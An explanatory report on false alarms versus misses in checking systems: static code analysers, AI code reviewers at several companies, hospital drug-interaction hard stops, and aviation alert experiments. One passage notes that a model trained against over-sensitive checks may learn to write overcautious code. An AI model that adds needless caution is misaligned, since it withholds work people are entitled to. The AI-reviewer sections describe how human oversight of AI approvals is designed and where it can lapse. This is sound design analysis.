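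*An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) measured how often unsound assumptions fail in practice for Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET languages. The researchers added code to six open-source projects to record whether Clousot's assumptions held while the programs ran. Clousot had analysed a third of the methods, the small units of a program, without any unsound assumption. Test runs violated the assumptions in 2–26% of the remaining methods. The researchers inspected those methods by hand and found no error that Clousot had missed for this reason. The result is reassuring about ordinary programming mistakes, at least in code that the test runs reached.

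The manifesto lists security analysis among the uses for which unsoundness is acceptable, but attackers look for what a tool misses. Someone who can contribute code to a project can put the harmful part inside an *eval* call, knowing that the checker will skip it. Even an attacker who only studies other people's code has reason to start with the features that popular tools ignore, because developers will have fixed many of the flaws elsewhere. An unsound tool still helps by removing flaws that attackers could have used, but a lack of warnings isn't evidence that a program is safe from someone who knows how the tool works.

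Facebook's security checker, Zoncolan, errs further towards reporting. It traces data from users to sensitive operations, and where it can't tell which function a call will reach, it considers every candidate. This catches more flaws but raises more false alarms, so Zoncolan comments directly on a change only for its most reliable categories. Less certain findings go to a security engineer on duty, who can block the change, and specialists search the full list. In one six-month period, Zoncolan found more severe flaws than either manual security reviews or outside researchers' reports. Facebook knew of about 11 flaws that Zoncolan should have found but missed.

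Other researchers have tried to guarantee the opposite, that every reported bug is real. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. Its developers proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only true races, but they gave up on proving programs free of races.

In 2020, Peter O'Hearn, one of the researchers behind Infer, provided a general theory for such tools, called incorrectness logic. A tool built on this logic considers only outcomes that can happen, whereas the kernel's verifier over-approximates. Suppose a program reads element *a* of an array numbered 0 to 7, and *a* can be anything from 0 to 20. The tool may consider only *a* = 9 and ignore the other values. Because 9 can occur and lies outside the array, the bug is real. Ignoring cases can make the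 tool miss bugs, but it can't cause a false alarm.

Developers may not act on a report even when it is true. By March 2018, they had fixed only about half of RacerD's reports, so roughly half were effective false positives by Google's definition. Facebook kept the tool, and its engineers welcomed the reports, because races are hard to find by other means. This is a good argument against applying a 10% ceiling to every kind of bug.

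### AI reviewers and the advisory default

AI models can find mistakes that no fixed pattern describes, such as code that contradicts an earlier design decision. Companies have adopted them as reviewers partly because AI agents now write code faster than people can read it. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, significant lines in a typical change rose by 106% in a year and changes per developer rose by 51%. The share of changes reviewed within a day was falling.

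OpenAI trained its reviewer to make fewer, more reliable comments, even though it would then miss more bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that users bypass a noisy tool, however capable it is. They give a formula for the value of a comment. If *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves when correct, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the value is

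*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

The value is positive when *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*). Unlike the formula for a gate, this one includes the time the reader spends checking a comment even when it is right. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm does a further ten minutes' damage. The reviewer should then comment whenever the chance of being right exceeds 21%. With the same saving and checking time, Google's 90% threshold makes sense only if each false alarm does about eight hours' damage. Lost trust could conceivably do that much, since one bad comment may lead a developer to skip several good ones, but nobody in these studies measured it.

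In practice, OpenAI's reviewer falls between those two figures. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions users left were positive. Nearly half the comments led to no change, and that share would be far above Google's ceiling if Google counted the same way. DoorDash also judges its AI agent, which reviews more than 10,000 proposed changes in a typical week, by whether engineers change their code in response.

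OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. In training, automatic checks should catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues accept that the checks will be over-sensitive. No developer has to read the alarms, but a model that learns to satisfy an over-sensitive check may write overcautious code.

Dropbox has made most of its AI findings advisory. *How Dropbox uses MCP and Dash to close the design-to-code security gap* (Breitenbach and Mishra, 2026) describes a reviewer that retrieves the security requirements for a feature and compares them with the code. This is useful because only 12% of the code changes that implemented a reviewed design linked back to the review. The reviewer's findings stay advisory unless the system confirms a gap between the approved design and the code, because Breitenbach and Mishra believe false positives destroy trust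 faster than true positives build it. They offer this as a design principle and publish no error rate. Mishra told InfoQ (2026) that the company did not want developers to believe that the AI had certified their code.

Anthropic's commercial reviewer also leaves the decision to people. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, its findings neither approve nor block a change, and a review that crashes or times out doesn't block the change either, so the check fails open. Customers can use the findings to build their own blocking check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted the tool. This figure doesn't measure how often the tool's comments are right.

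Some companies let an AI reviewer block changes. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a reviewer that sorts its findings by severity. It blocks a change if it finds a critical problem, meaning one that could cause an outage or that an attacker could exploit. A single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't prevent approval. An engineer in a hurry can write "break glass" to force approval. Cloudflare thus blocks changes only when a miss would be very harmful, and the override limits the harm from a false block.

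The team that builds Claude Code blocks changes more readily than Google does. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that any open finding from the AI bug or security review blocks a change. Before a finding counts, other AI agents vote on whether it is real. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code and usually fixes the problems it finds before a person looks, so a false block probably takes more computing time than human time, which would justify a lower threshold for blocking than Google's.

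Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it later had to undo fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have undone a fifth more changes in total. The team also uses tests, gradual releases and quick rollbacks, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the AI block.

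So far, AI comments do not seem to have relieved human reviewers. Murphy-Hill surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. Someone still has to read each comment, and the only way to save all of that time is to let the AI approve changes alone.

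Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can count towards the approvals that a change needs (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The setting is off by default. If a team turns it on and requires no other approval, a bug that Copilot misses can enter the code without anyone having read the change, which strengthens the case for Rule A. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk even for a reviewer that only comments, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. GitHub lets administrators choose which files Copilot may approve. The Claude Code team lets some low-risk changes through without human approval but always requires it for certain parts of its code.

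## Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals: trials of a warning and a near-complete stop

Some drugs are more dangerous together than apart. Warfarin, for example, thins the blood to prevent clots, and many common painkillers and some antibiotics make patients who take it more likely to bleed. Hospital doctors order drugs through software called computerised physician order entry, which checks each new order against the patient's other drugs using a list of known interactions. When it finds an interaction, it can show a warning or refuse the order.

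Hospitals call a warning a "soft stop" and a block a "hard stop". A soft stop can be passive, with a message the doctor can ignore, or interruptive, with a window the doctor must answer before continuing. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, also uses the term "nearly hard stop" for an alert that blocks the order unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs.

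In August 2006 a team led by the epidemiologist Brian Strom began two randomised trials at the same two Philadelphia hospitals. One tested a warning that interrupted the prescriber, and the other tested a near-complete stop. The participants were resident physicians (doctors still in training) and nurse practitioners (nurses qualified to prescribe).

### A warning that demanded an answer

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with an NSAID, a type of painkiller such as ibuprofen. The hospitals' commercial software already showed a passive message about this pair. The team randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to keep that message or receive a new alert that required a response. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal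 Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the researchers expected clinicians to be less likely to prescribe the pair if they had to pause and enter a reason for overriding the alert.

Over 16 months, clinicians who had to respond to the new alert gave up the drug after 114 of 464 alerts (25%), compared with 154 of 560 (28%) for those who saw the passive message. After statistical adjustment, the odds of going ahead with the drug were 1.22 times as high with the new alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This result is compatible with a modest benefit from the new alert, but also with a doubling of the odds that clinicians would go ahead.

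Doctors can get past the alert window by giving a reason, without thinking much about it or looking at the order again. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One said that nobody had explained how to respond to alerts, "so you just choose something that makes sense".

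### A stop that worked and had to end

*Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (Strom, Schinnar, Aberra and colleagues, 2010) describes the other trial, which tested an alert about prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom told Penn Medicine that the interaction between these drugs was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

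The team randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered the pair saw a message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could get past this by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by leaving the software and telephoning the pharmacist. In the control group, the pharmacist telephoned the prescriber about the problem, as was usual at the hospital.

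Clinicians who received the near-complete stop did not reorder the drug within ten minutes for 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The university's ethics board at first rejected the study because it thought the stop so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group would be wrong. It later agreed only on condition that someone monitored the patients for harm. The monitoring found four patients whose treatment the stop had delayed. The trial ended in February 2007, after six months.

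A physician's blog post, *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), describes the four cases. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, although the hospital's infectious disease specialists had recommended it, and another never got it. The other two patients waited one day and three days for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm.

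| | NSAID trial | Antibiotic trial |
|---|---|---|
| What the tested alert did | Asked for a reason, then let the order through | Refused the order, with two exceptions |
| What the control group had | A passive message | A call from the pharmacist |
| Clinician gave up the drug, tested alert | 25% of 464 alerts | 57% of 194 alerts |
| Clinician gave up the drug, control | 28% of 560 alerts | 14% of 148 alerts |
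| Reported delays to treatment | None in the published summary | Four patients |

The refusal can't be credited with the whole gap between 25% and 57%, because the drugs differed too. An NSAID is easier to give up, for instance, because patients can often take another painkiller. But the refusal did change what clinicians did, unlike the demand for a reason. The comparison within the antibiotic trial was randomized, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

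### How a correct match becomes a false block

The software in the antibiotic trial correctly detected the drug pair in these four cases. Each patient was taking one of the drugs, or about to start it, and a clinician had ordered the other. But the list of pairs shows only that two drugs interact. Whether a patient should have both depends on the patient's other conditions, the alternatives, and whether staff can watch for bleeding.

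About 300 patients a year received both drugs at the Pennsylvania hospitals, according to Penn Medicine, and some, including some patients with HIV, needed both. The blog's author adds that doctors can prescribe the pair safely enough if they frequently test how fast the patient's blood clots, which is easy in a hospital. David Bates, a Boston physician and patient-safety researcher, wrote an editorial to accompany the trial. According to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, he pointed out that this antibiotic is the best available drug for some serious infections. He thought the delay was more dangerous than the combination for the patients who went without it.

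In the formula for a gate, *p* has to be the probability that the order would do the patient more harm than good, not the probability that the two drugs are on the chart together, which is close to 100% whenever the alert fires. Rule B allows a block when the check is almost certainly right, so a designer who confuses the two probabilities could follow the rule and still block beneficial treatment.

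The designers of the Philadelphia stop knew that some patients needed both drugs, so they let clinicians proceed by entering *Pneumocystis* prevention as the reason. Clinicians with any other good reason had to make a telephone call. Strom thought the delays probably happened because something distracted clinicians partway through and they never made the call.

This weakens Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing by default, which was that people quickly notice a mistaken refusal. A programmer whose code won't load knows it at once and has every reason to try again, but a doctor who turns to the next patient may forget that the order failed. The patient, who goes without the drug, usually doesn't know that a doctor ordered it. In one of the four cases, nobody had corrected the refusal after three days.

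The trial's measure of success had the same limitation, because it counted any alert after which the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. A doctor who chose a safer antibiotic counted as a success, and so did one who meant to call the pharmacist but forgot. The 57.2% therefore measures how strongly the stop changed behaviour, but not how often the change was good for the patient.

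At the control group's rate, clinicians would have given up about 26 of the 194 orders. They gave up 111, or 85 more. The monitors found four delays to treatment that patients needed, about one for every 21 extra orders given up. None of the four patients came to harm, but the delays put them at risk. On these rough figures, the stop made patients safer overall only if the extra orders would have carried, on average, more than a twenty-first of the risk of one of the delays. Most patients who take both drugs for a few days don't bleed seriously, but a serious bleed can kill, so it isn't obvious whether the orders carried that much risk. The study did not evaluate patients' outcomes, so we can't tell from it. It did show that a block can cause serious delays even when it concerns one of the few interactions that everyone agrees are dangerous.

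### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Most hospital alerts are soft stops, and doctors override most of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato, Wong and colleagues, 2020) examined more than 16,000 interaction alerts from a newly installed commercial system and found that clinicians had overridden nearly 96%.

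Google would disable a code checker that did nearly as badly. But an override isn't quite the same as Google's effective false positive, because a doctor can override an alert and still act on it. One of the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding in the studies was "will monitor". If a doctor overrides an alert to prescribe warfarin with an interacting antibiotic but orders extra blood tests, the alert has still served its purpose, provided the tests take place.

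Many of the studies in the review asked pharmacists or doctors to go through the overrides and judge whether each was appropriate, usually against published guidelines. The share they approved ran from 29.4% to 100% across studies, and it depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
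| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14–57% |

The range for drug interactions is too wide to support a general conclusion about interaction alerts. Two of the studies took place in intensive care units at about the same time. In one, doctors overrode about 87% of interaction alerts, and the reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 92%, and the reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Differences in the alerts or in the reviewers' standards could explain this, but the first study did not report its criteria. Someone who knew only the two override rates would have thought the hospitals had the same problem.

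Some overrides harm patients. Only five of the 23 studies examined this harm, and Poly and colleagues report that all five found more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

### Overload or desensitisation

The usual explanation for these overrides is alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a doctor gets more alerts than there is time to sort, many of them uninformative, and starts to dismiss useful ones too. In desensitisation, a doctor responds to an alert when it is new but gradually stops noticing it.

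Overload and desensitisation call for different remedies. A hospital whose doctors are overloaded should remove uninformative alerts. If they are desensitised, it could retire old alerts or change how those alerts look.

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations using records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. The clinicians received about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and nearly 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. The typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year.

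The results were clearer for reminders. Clinicians who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders per visit accepted 15.8% of them, while those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. In a model that adjusted for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year, and each five-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance, which suggests that alerts wear clinicians down in a way that a busy practice alone does not.

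The researchers looked for desensitisation by tracking acceptance of six new reminders from the month they appeared. Acceptance did not start high and then decline, as would be expected with desensitisation. In an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial, the response rate did decline, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

These findings favour overload, but not conclusively. The study was observational, and low acceptance could have caused the repeats, since a reminder that a clinician dismisses may well come up again at the next visit. The test for desensitisation also began late, when clinicians already saw thousands of reminders a year. By then they might have stopped paying attention to reminders in general, including new ones.

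The drug alerts were harder to study because physicians accepted only 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%. The links with repetition and with patients' complexity were in the same direction as for reminders, but they were no longer statistically significant in the full model, since a rate already close to zero can't fall much further.

The number of alerts could also help explain why requiring clinicians to give a reason failed in Philadelphia. The NSAID trial produced 1,024 alerts for 1,963 clinicians over 16 months, or about one for every two clinicians, so few of them can have grown tired of that particular alert. If fatigue was to blame, it came from the other alerts in the system. Miller, Boro and colleagues (2011) found that clinicians at a US veterans' hospital were more likely to respond inappropriately to a critical warfarin alert if less important alerts appeared at the same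 time.

The nearly hard stop appeared even less often, with about one alert for every five clinicians in its group, so it is impossible to know how well it would have worked if the hospitals had used the same design for hundreds of drug pairs. Clinicians might have learned to call the pharmacist automatically, or to enter *Pneumocystis* prevention as the reason whether or not it was true.

In the Australian interviews, doctors described both mechanisms. Some failed to see alerts, some recognised them by colour or layout and dismissed them unread, and others tired of working out what they meant. One doctor said that making a mistake had made them more attentive for a while, until the habit of clicking through returned. But some doctors who dismissed familiar alerts within a second did not feel fatigued, and some still found those alerts useful as a quick prompt. An expert who correctly recognises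 an irrelevant alert can also override it quickly, and the software records that override the same way as a careless one.

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers measure alert fatigue across 22 systematic reviews. Only one review had a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

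Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue caused the overrides, doctors would override all types of alert at similar rates, whether or not the alerts mattered. They discuss a study of outpatient clinics in which this did not happen. According to Poly and colleagues' review, doctors there overrode 77% of allergy alerts, and reviewers judged 92% of those overrides appropriate. The doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts, but only 12% of those overrides were appropriate. They treated the two types of alert differently, but seem to have misjudged which type mattered. A hospital that responded by showing fewer interaction alerts would risk missing dangerous pairs, because the doctors needed clearer information about how serious the interactions were, not fewer alerts.

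Ray and colleagues would instead diagnose fatigue from a lasting fall in appropriate responses below an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it would be hard to apply to the New York drug alerts. If a hospital starts counting only after years of constant alerts, the response rate may already be very low and steady, leaving no fall to detect.

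Rule B recommends letting warnings fire freely. The case against this is good, but not as simple as the override rates make it look. Clinicians who get more alerts respond to fewer of them, and the less important alerts seem to take attention from the important ones. Alarm researchers call this a loss of compliance. It is unclear how much of it comes from false alarms and how much from true ones that are badly explained.

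### Whether alerts and hard stops help patients

A warning that doctors usually override can still be worth having if it changes a few dangerous orders. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* and found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them (84%).

That figure overstates the benefit of the alerts. Eight of the 13 randomised trials (62%) found an improvement, compared with 50 of the 56 weaker studies (89%). Most of the weaker studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, and only 12 of the 56 allowed for the time of year, although infections and prescriptions for them vary with the seasons.

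Better prescribing matters only if patients do better, but just 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes. Seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. One of the seven was a randomised trial in the Netherlands, where interaction alerts reduced the prescribing of high-risk drug combinations and patients spent less time in intensive care. That trial is the best reason not to generalise from Strom's NSAID trial to all warnings about drug pairs. Of the other four studies, two found no significant effect, one found a rise in surgical infections, and one was the Philadelphia trial of the near-complete stop.

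*Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*, a 2018 review by Emily Powers and colleagues, is the main source on hard stops. Hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them directly. According to TechTarget, the two did equally well in the fourth, which concerned the renewal of orders to restrain patients. The review also lists problems with hard stops: clinicians found ways to avoid them, alerts became more frequent, and patients waited longer for care. Two studies reported that clinicians accepted the stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely the stops appeared.

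The simple formula for a gate does not account for workarounds. If a doctor enters a false diagnosis to get past a stop, the order still goes through, and the patient's record now contains an error that may mislead the next doctor. This becomes more tempting when a stop is harder to override honestly. Strom suggested making the process less complicated to reduce the risk of delays. A hospital could also have the software send each blocked order straight to the pharmacist, so that a busy doctor would not have to remember to call.

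After the trial, the Pennsylvania hospitals kept their old practice of having the pharmacist call the prescriber about the pair. The calls take staff time and, on the trial's figures, change far fewer orders, but they let the pharmacist ask why the patient needs both drugs. Strom would reserve hard stops for cases with no alternative. His example was an order for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Failing to stop that order could injure a child for life, whereas a mistaken block would leave someone's acne untreated for a few days.

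## Cockpit traffic alerts: how false alarms and misses change what people do

Much of the hospital evidence on alert fatigue compares clinicians who happened to receive many alerts with others who received few, so it can't show how much of the difference in their behavior false alarms caused. Aviation psychologists have run experiments in which they control how many false alarms or misses an alert produces and watch how people use it.

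Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, tested an alert for a cockpit screen that shows nearby aircraft. Student pilots used a joystick to hold a drifting cursor inside a target, which stood in for flying the plane, while a new aircraft appeared on the traffic display every ten seconds. They had to click on any aircraft that would pass within three nautical miles, which counted as a conflict. When the software predicted a conflict, the border of the display changed colour or a synthetic voice spoke. The researchers told the pilots that the alert would miss some conflicts and flag some harmless aircraft, and asked them to give steering slightly more weight than traffic.

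Twelve pilots used an alert with a neutral threshold, which produced as many misses as false alarms. In a second experiment, twelve others used one with a lower threshold, which produced four false alarms for every miss.

| | Neutral alert | Alarm-prone alert |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts flagged | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 46 (91%) |
| Harmless aircraft flagged | 10 of 34 (29%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Alerts that were right | 36 of 46 (78%) | 42 of 58 (72%) |
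| Silences that were right | 24 of 34 (71%) | 18 of 22 (82%) |
| Pilots' accuracy (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Steering error | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The first four rows describe a plain on-off alert. The last two average over every version of the alert that each group used. d′ ("d-prime") measures how well someone tells conflicts from harmless passes, regardless of how readily they report conflicts. A pilot with equal rates of misses and false alarms would be right about 83% of the time with a d′ of 1.89, and about 95% with a d′ of 3.38.

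Pilots whose alert was prone to false alarms did better at both tasks, even though nearly half of all harmless aircraft set it off. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers have good reason to prefer false alarms to misses in a system like this.

### Compliance and reliance

They explained such results with a distinction drawn by the engineer Joachim Meyer. Compliance is acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance is trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms make any given alarm less likely to be right, so they should mainly reduce compliance, and people respond late or not at all. Misses make silence less likely to mean that all is well, so they should mainly reduce reliance, and people keep checking the traffic themselves and neglect their other work.

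The steering results fit this account. The lower threshold raised the share of silences that were right from 71% to 82%, so pilots had less need to look at the traffic and could steer more. The share of alerts that were right fell only from 78% to 72%, so pilots had little new reason to distrust an alarm.

The evidence on compliance is less clear than the study's abstract suggests. Wickens and Colcombe report there that compliance fell as false alerts increased, but average response times in the two experiments did not differ significantly. Pilots with the alarm-prone alert were about a second slower only when steering was easy or when the alert had more than two levels. With the plain on-off alert, compliance rose along with reliance in their analysis.

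The jump in accuracy is harder to explain. The alert itself was only slightly better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft in the second experiment. The researchers suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to become obvious. But responses weren't slower overall, and the researchers concede that the improvement "remains to be explained". The two experiments used different pilots, so chance differences between the two small groups may have contributed, even though their experience was similar.

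In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether the two kinds of trust are separate. Thirty-two students did a similar steering task while watching a gauge for failures. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Its safe range changed every 30 seconds, and students had to work out whether the needle had left it. A failure occurred in half of the 80 trials.

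One group had no alert, and a second had an alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
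| Accuracy in detecting failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time to failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |

Misses reduced students' reliance on the alert but not their compliance with it, as Meyer's distinction predicts. When the miss-prone alert sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect alert. They had stopped relying on its silence, though, and caught 95% of the failures it missed.

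False alarms did more harm than misses. Students whose alert gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect alert, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse while the alert was silent, even though it never missed a problem and they could have ignored the gauge until it sounded. False alarms therefore reduced both compliance and reliance, whereas misses reduced only reliance.

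Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses, so those who hear many false alarms may come to distrust the whole system. They also consider an explanation that does not depend on distrust. The alarm-prone alert sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always within the first 12 seconds, and was wrong 44% of the time. A student who expected to have to judge an alarm within seconds had good reason to read the gauge beforehand.

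The two studies support opposite conclusions about which way an alert should err, but they tested very different alerts. The alert that did harm was right in 60% of trials, while the traffic alert was right about 75% of the time. Wickens and Colcombe estimate that people may do better to ignore an alert that is right less than about 75% of the time. Checking the alert was also easier on the traffic display, where a ring marked the three-mile limit, than on the other study's gauge, which required arithmetic.

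### Air traffic controllers and the "cry wolf" effect

Half of the aircraft in the cockpit experiment were on a conflict course, a far higher share than in real airspace. If only ten in every 1,000 were, the alarm-prone alert would, at the same rates, flag nine of them along with about 466 harmless aircraft, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. In the laboratory, moving from the neutral threshold to the lower one added one false alarm for each extra conflict caught. With the rarer conflicts, it would add more than 130. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to such conditions, where a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore real alerts after repeated false alarms, could grow.

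Air traffic controllers get similar alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in centres handling en-route traffic were nuisances, as were 91% of low-altitude warnings. They based the estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the figures can't also be evidence that nuisance alerts make controllers stop responding. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief.

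In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) directly tested whether controllers neglect true alerts more where false ones are common. They used radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more unanswered true alerts, slower responses, or more aircraft coming too close together.

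A comparison of five facilities could easily fail to detect a modest effect. The records show that controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which may explain the absence of a large one. They were already watching the traffic and used the alert as a backup. The finding is reassuring about experts who monitor a process continuously, but it is much weaker evidence about a doctor or a programmer who would not have looked for the problem without the warning.

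It also does not show that controllers can tolerate any number of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts from a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged 313 of them false. The alerts came only about once a day over 11 months, so they are very unlikely to have overloaded anyone, but a controller who knew how often they were false would have had little reason to believe the next one.

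### The alarm and the person as one detector

Sorkin and Woods's model explains how more alarms can help one person and harm another. It treats the alarm and the operator as two detectors in sequence:

1. The alarm receives noisy evidence about the process and sounds if the evidence passes its threshold.
2. The operator, once alerted, examines other noisy evidence and confirms or rejects the alarm.
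3. The operator acts on the combined result, so the errors that matter are those of the pair.

The operator can dismiss false alarms, but an operator who looks only when alerted can't catch a danger that the alarm missed. This favours a low alarm threshold. But every extra alarm takes time to examine, and a busy operator will check some carelessly or not at all, which favours a high threshold.

The choice between them depends on workload, as an invented example shows. Ten of 1,000 events are dangerous, and the same detector can run at either of two thresholds. The operator checks only events that trigger an alert, and always judges correctly after checking.

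| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers flagged | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | about 20 |
| Dangers caught if the operator checks every alert | 9 | 7 |
| Dangers caught if the operator has time for 30 alerts | 2 or 3 | 7 |

Suppose a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. A designer who looked at the alarm alone would choose the high threshold, because its total loss is 80, compared with 119 for the low threshold. But the low threshold would be better for an operator with time to check every alert, because checking removes the false alarms and the low threshold misses only one danger instead of three. The low threshold would be far worse for an operator who could check only 30 of its roughly 108 alerts, picked at random.

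In the full model, the alarm and the operator share some of their evidence, so a faulty sensor that misleads one may well mislead the other, and the second opinion is worth less than it appears. Operators can also look for danger without waiting for an alarm. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting the alarm threshold to suit the operator's workload.

According to Wickens and Colcombe, the model shows that an alarm may improve an operator's performance only if its false-alarm rate is relatively low. But their pilots did well with a rate of 47%, perhaps because they could check an alert with a quick look at the display.

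Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) studied people who could not check whether an alert was right. In a simulated chemical plant, 60 students did arithmetic while a new container arrived every six seconds. Three in ten containers were faulty, and the students had to decide which to repair from the alert alone. When the alert sounded, it was right 43% of the time for a group whose alert had a low threshold and 69% of the time for a group whose alert had a higher one.

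By the researchers' figures, the first alert should flag about 97% of the faulty containers and the second only about 74%. Yet the students with the second alert let fewer faulty containers through. All of them acted on every alarm, while most students with the first alert acted on only some. Anyone who acted on fewer than about three quarters of the first alert's alarms would miss more faults than someone who acted on all of the second's.

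This supports Rule A's advice that a warning should err towards silence, but that support depends on how the task penalised errors. Students lost two points for any wrong decision about a container, whether they missed a fault or repaired a sound one. With equal penalties, the earlier formula puts the threshold for acting at a 50% chance of a fault, so students were sensible to ignore an alarm that was right 43% of the time. If the penalty for a missed fault had been ten times that for a needless repair, they would have had good reason to act on every alarm.

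### Alerts that state their own confidence

An on-off alert gives the same signal for a near-certain collision and a doubtful one. A graded alert, which researchers call a likelihood alarm, has two or more levels of warning, so people can save their attention for the more likely dangers.

Early evidence favoured graded alerts. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) had people do a steering task while monitoring four displayed numbers for a signal. They found that graded alerts could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to the load. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the graded alert helped with monitoring when steering was difficult.

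Adding a third alert level for close calls, signaled by an amber border or the spoken word "traffic", did not help the pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's study. In the neutral experiment, average steering error was 282 with this graded alert and 265 with the alert that lacked the third level. When steering was hard, pilots also responded to conflicts more slowly with the graded alert. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* tested people who could check an alert against other data, and found no advantage for graded alerts when checking became more demanding.

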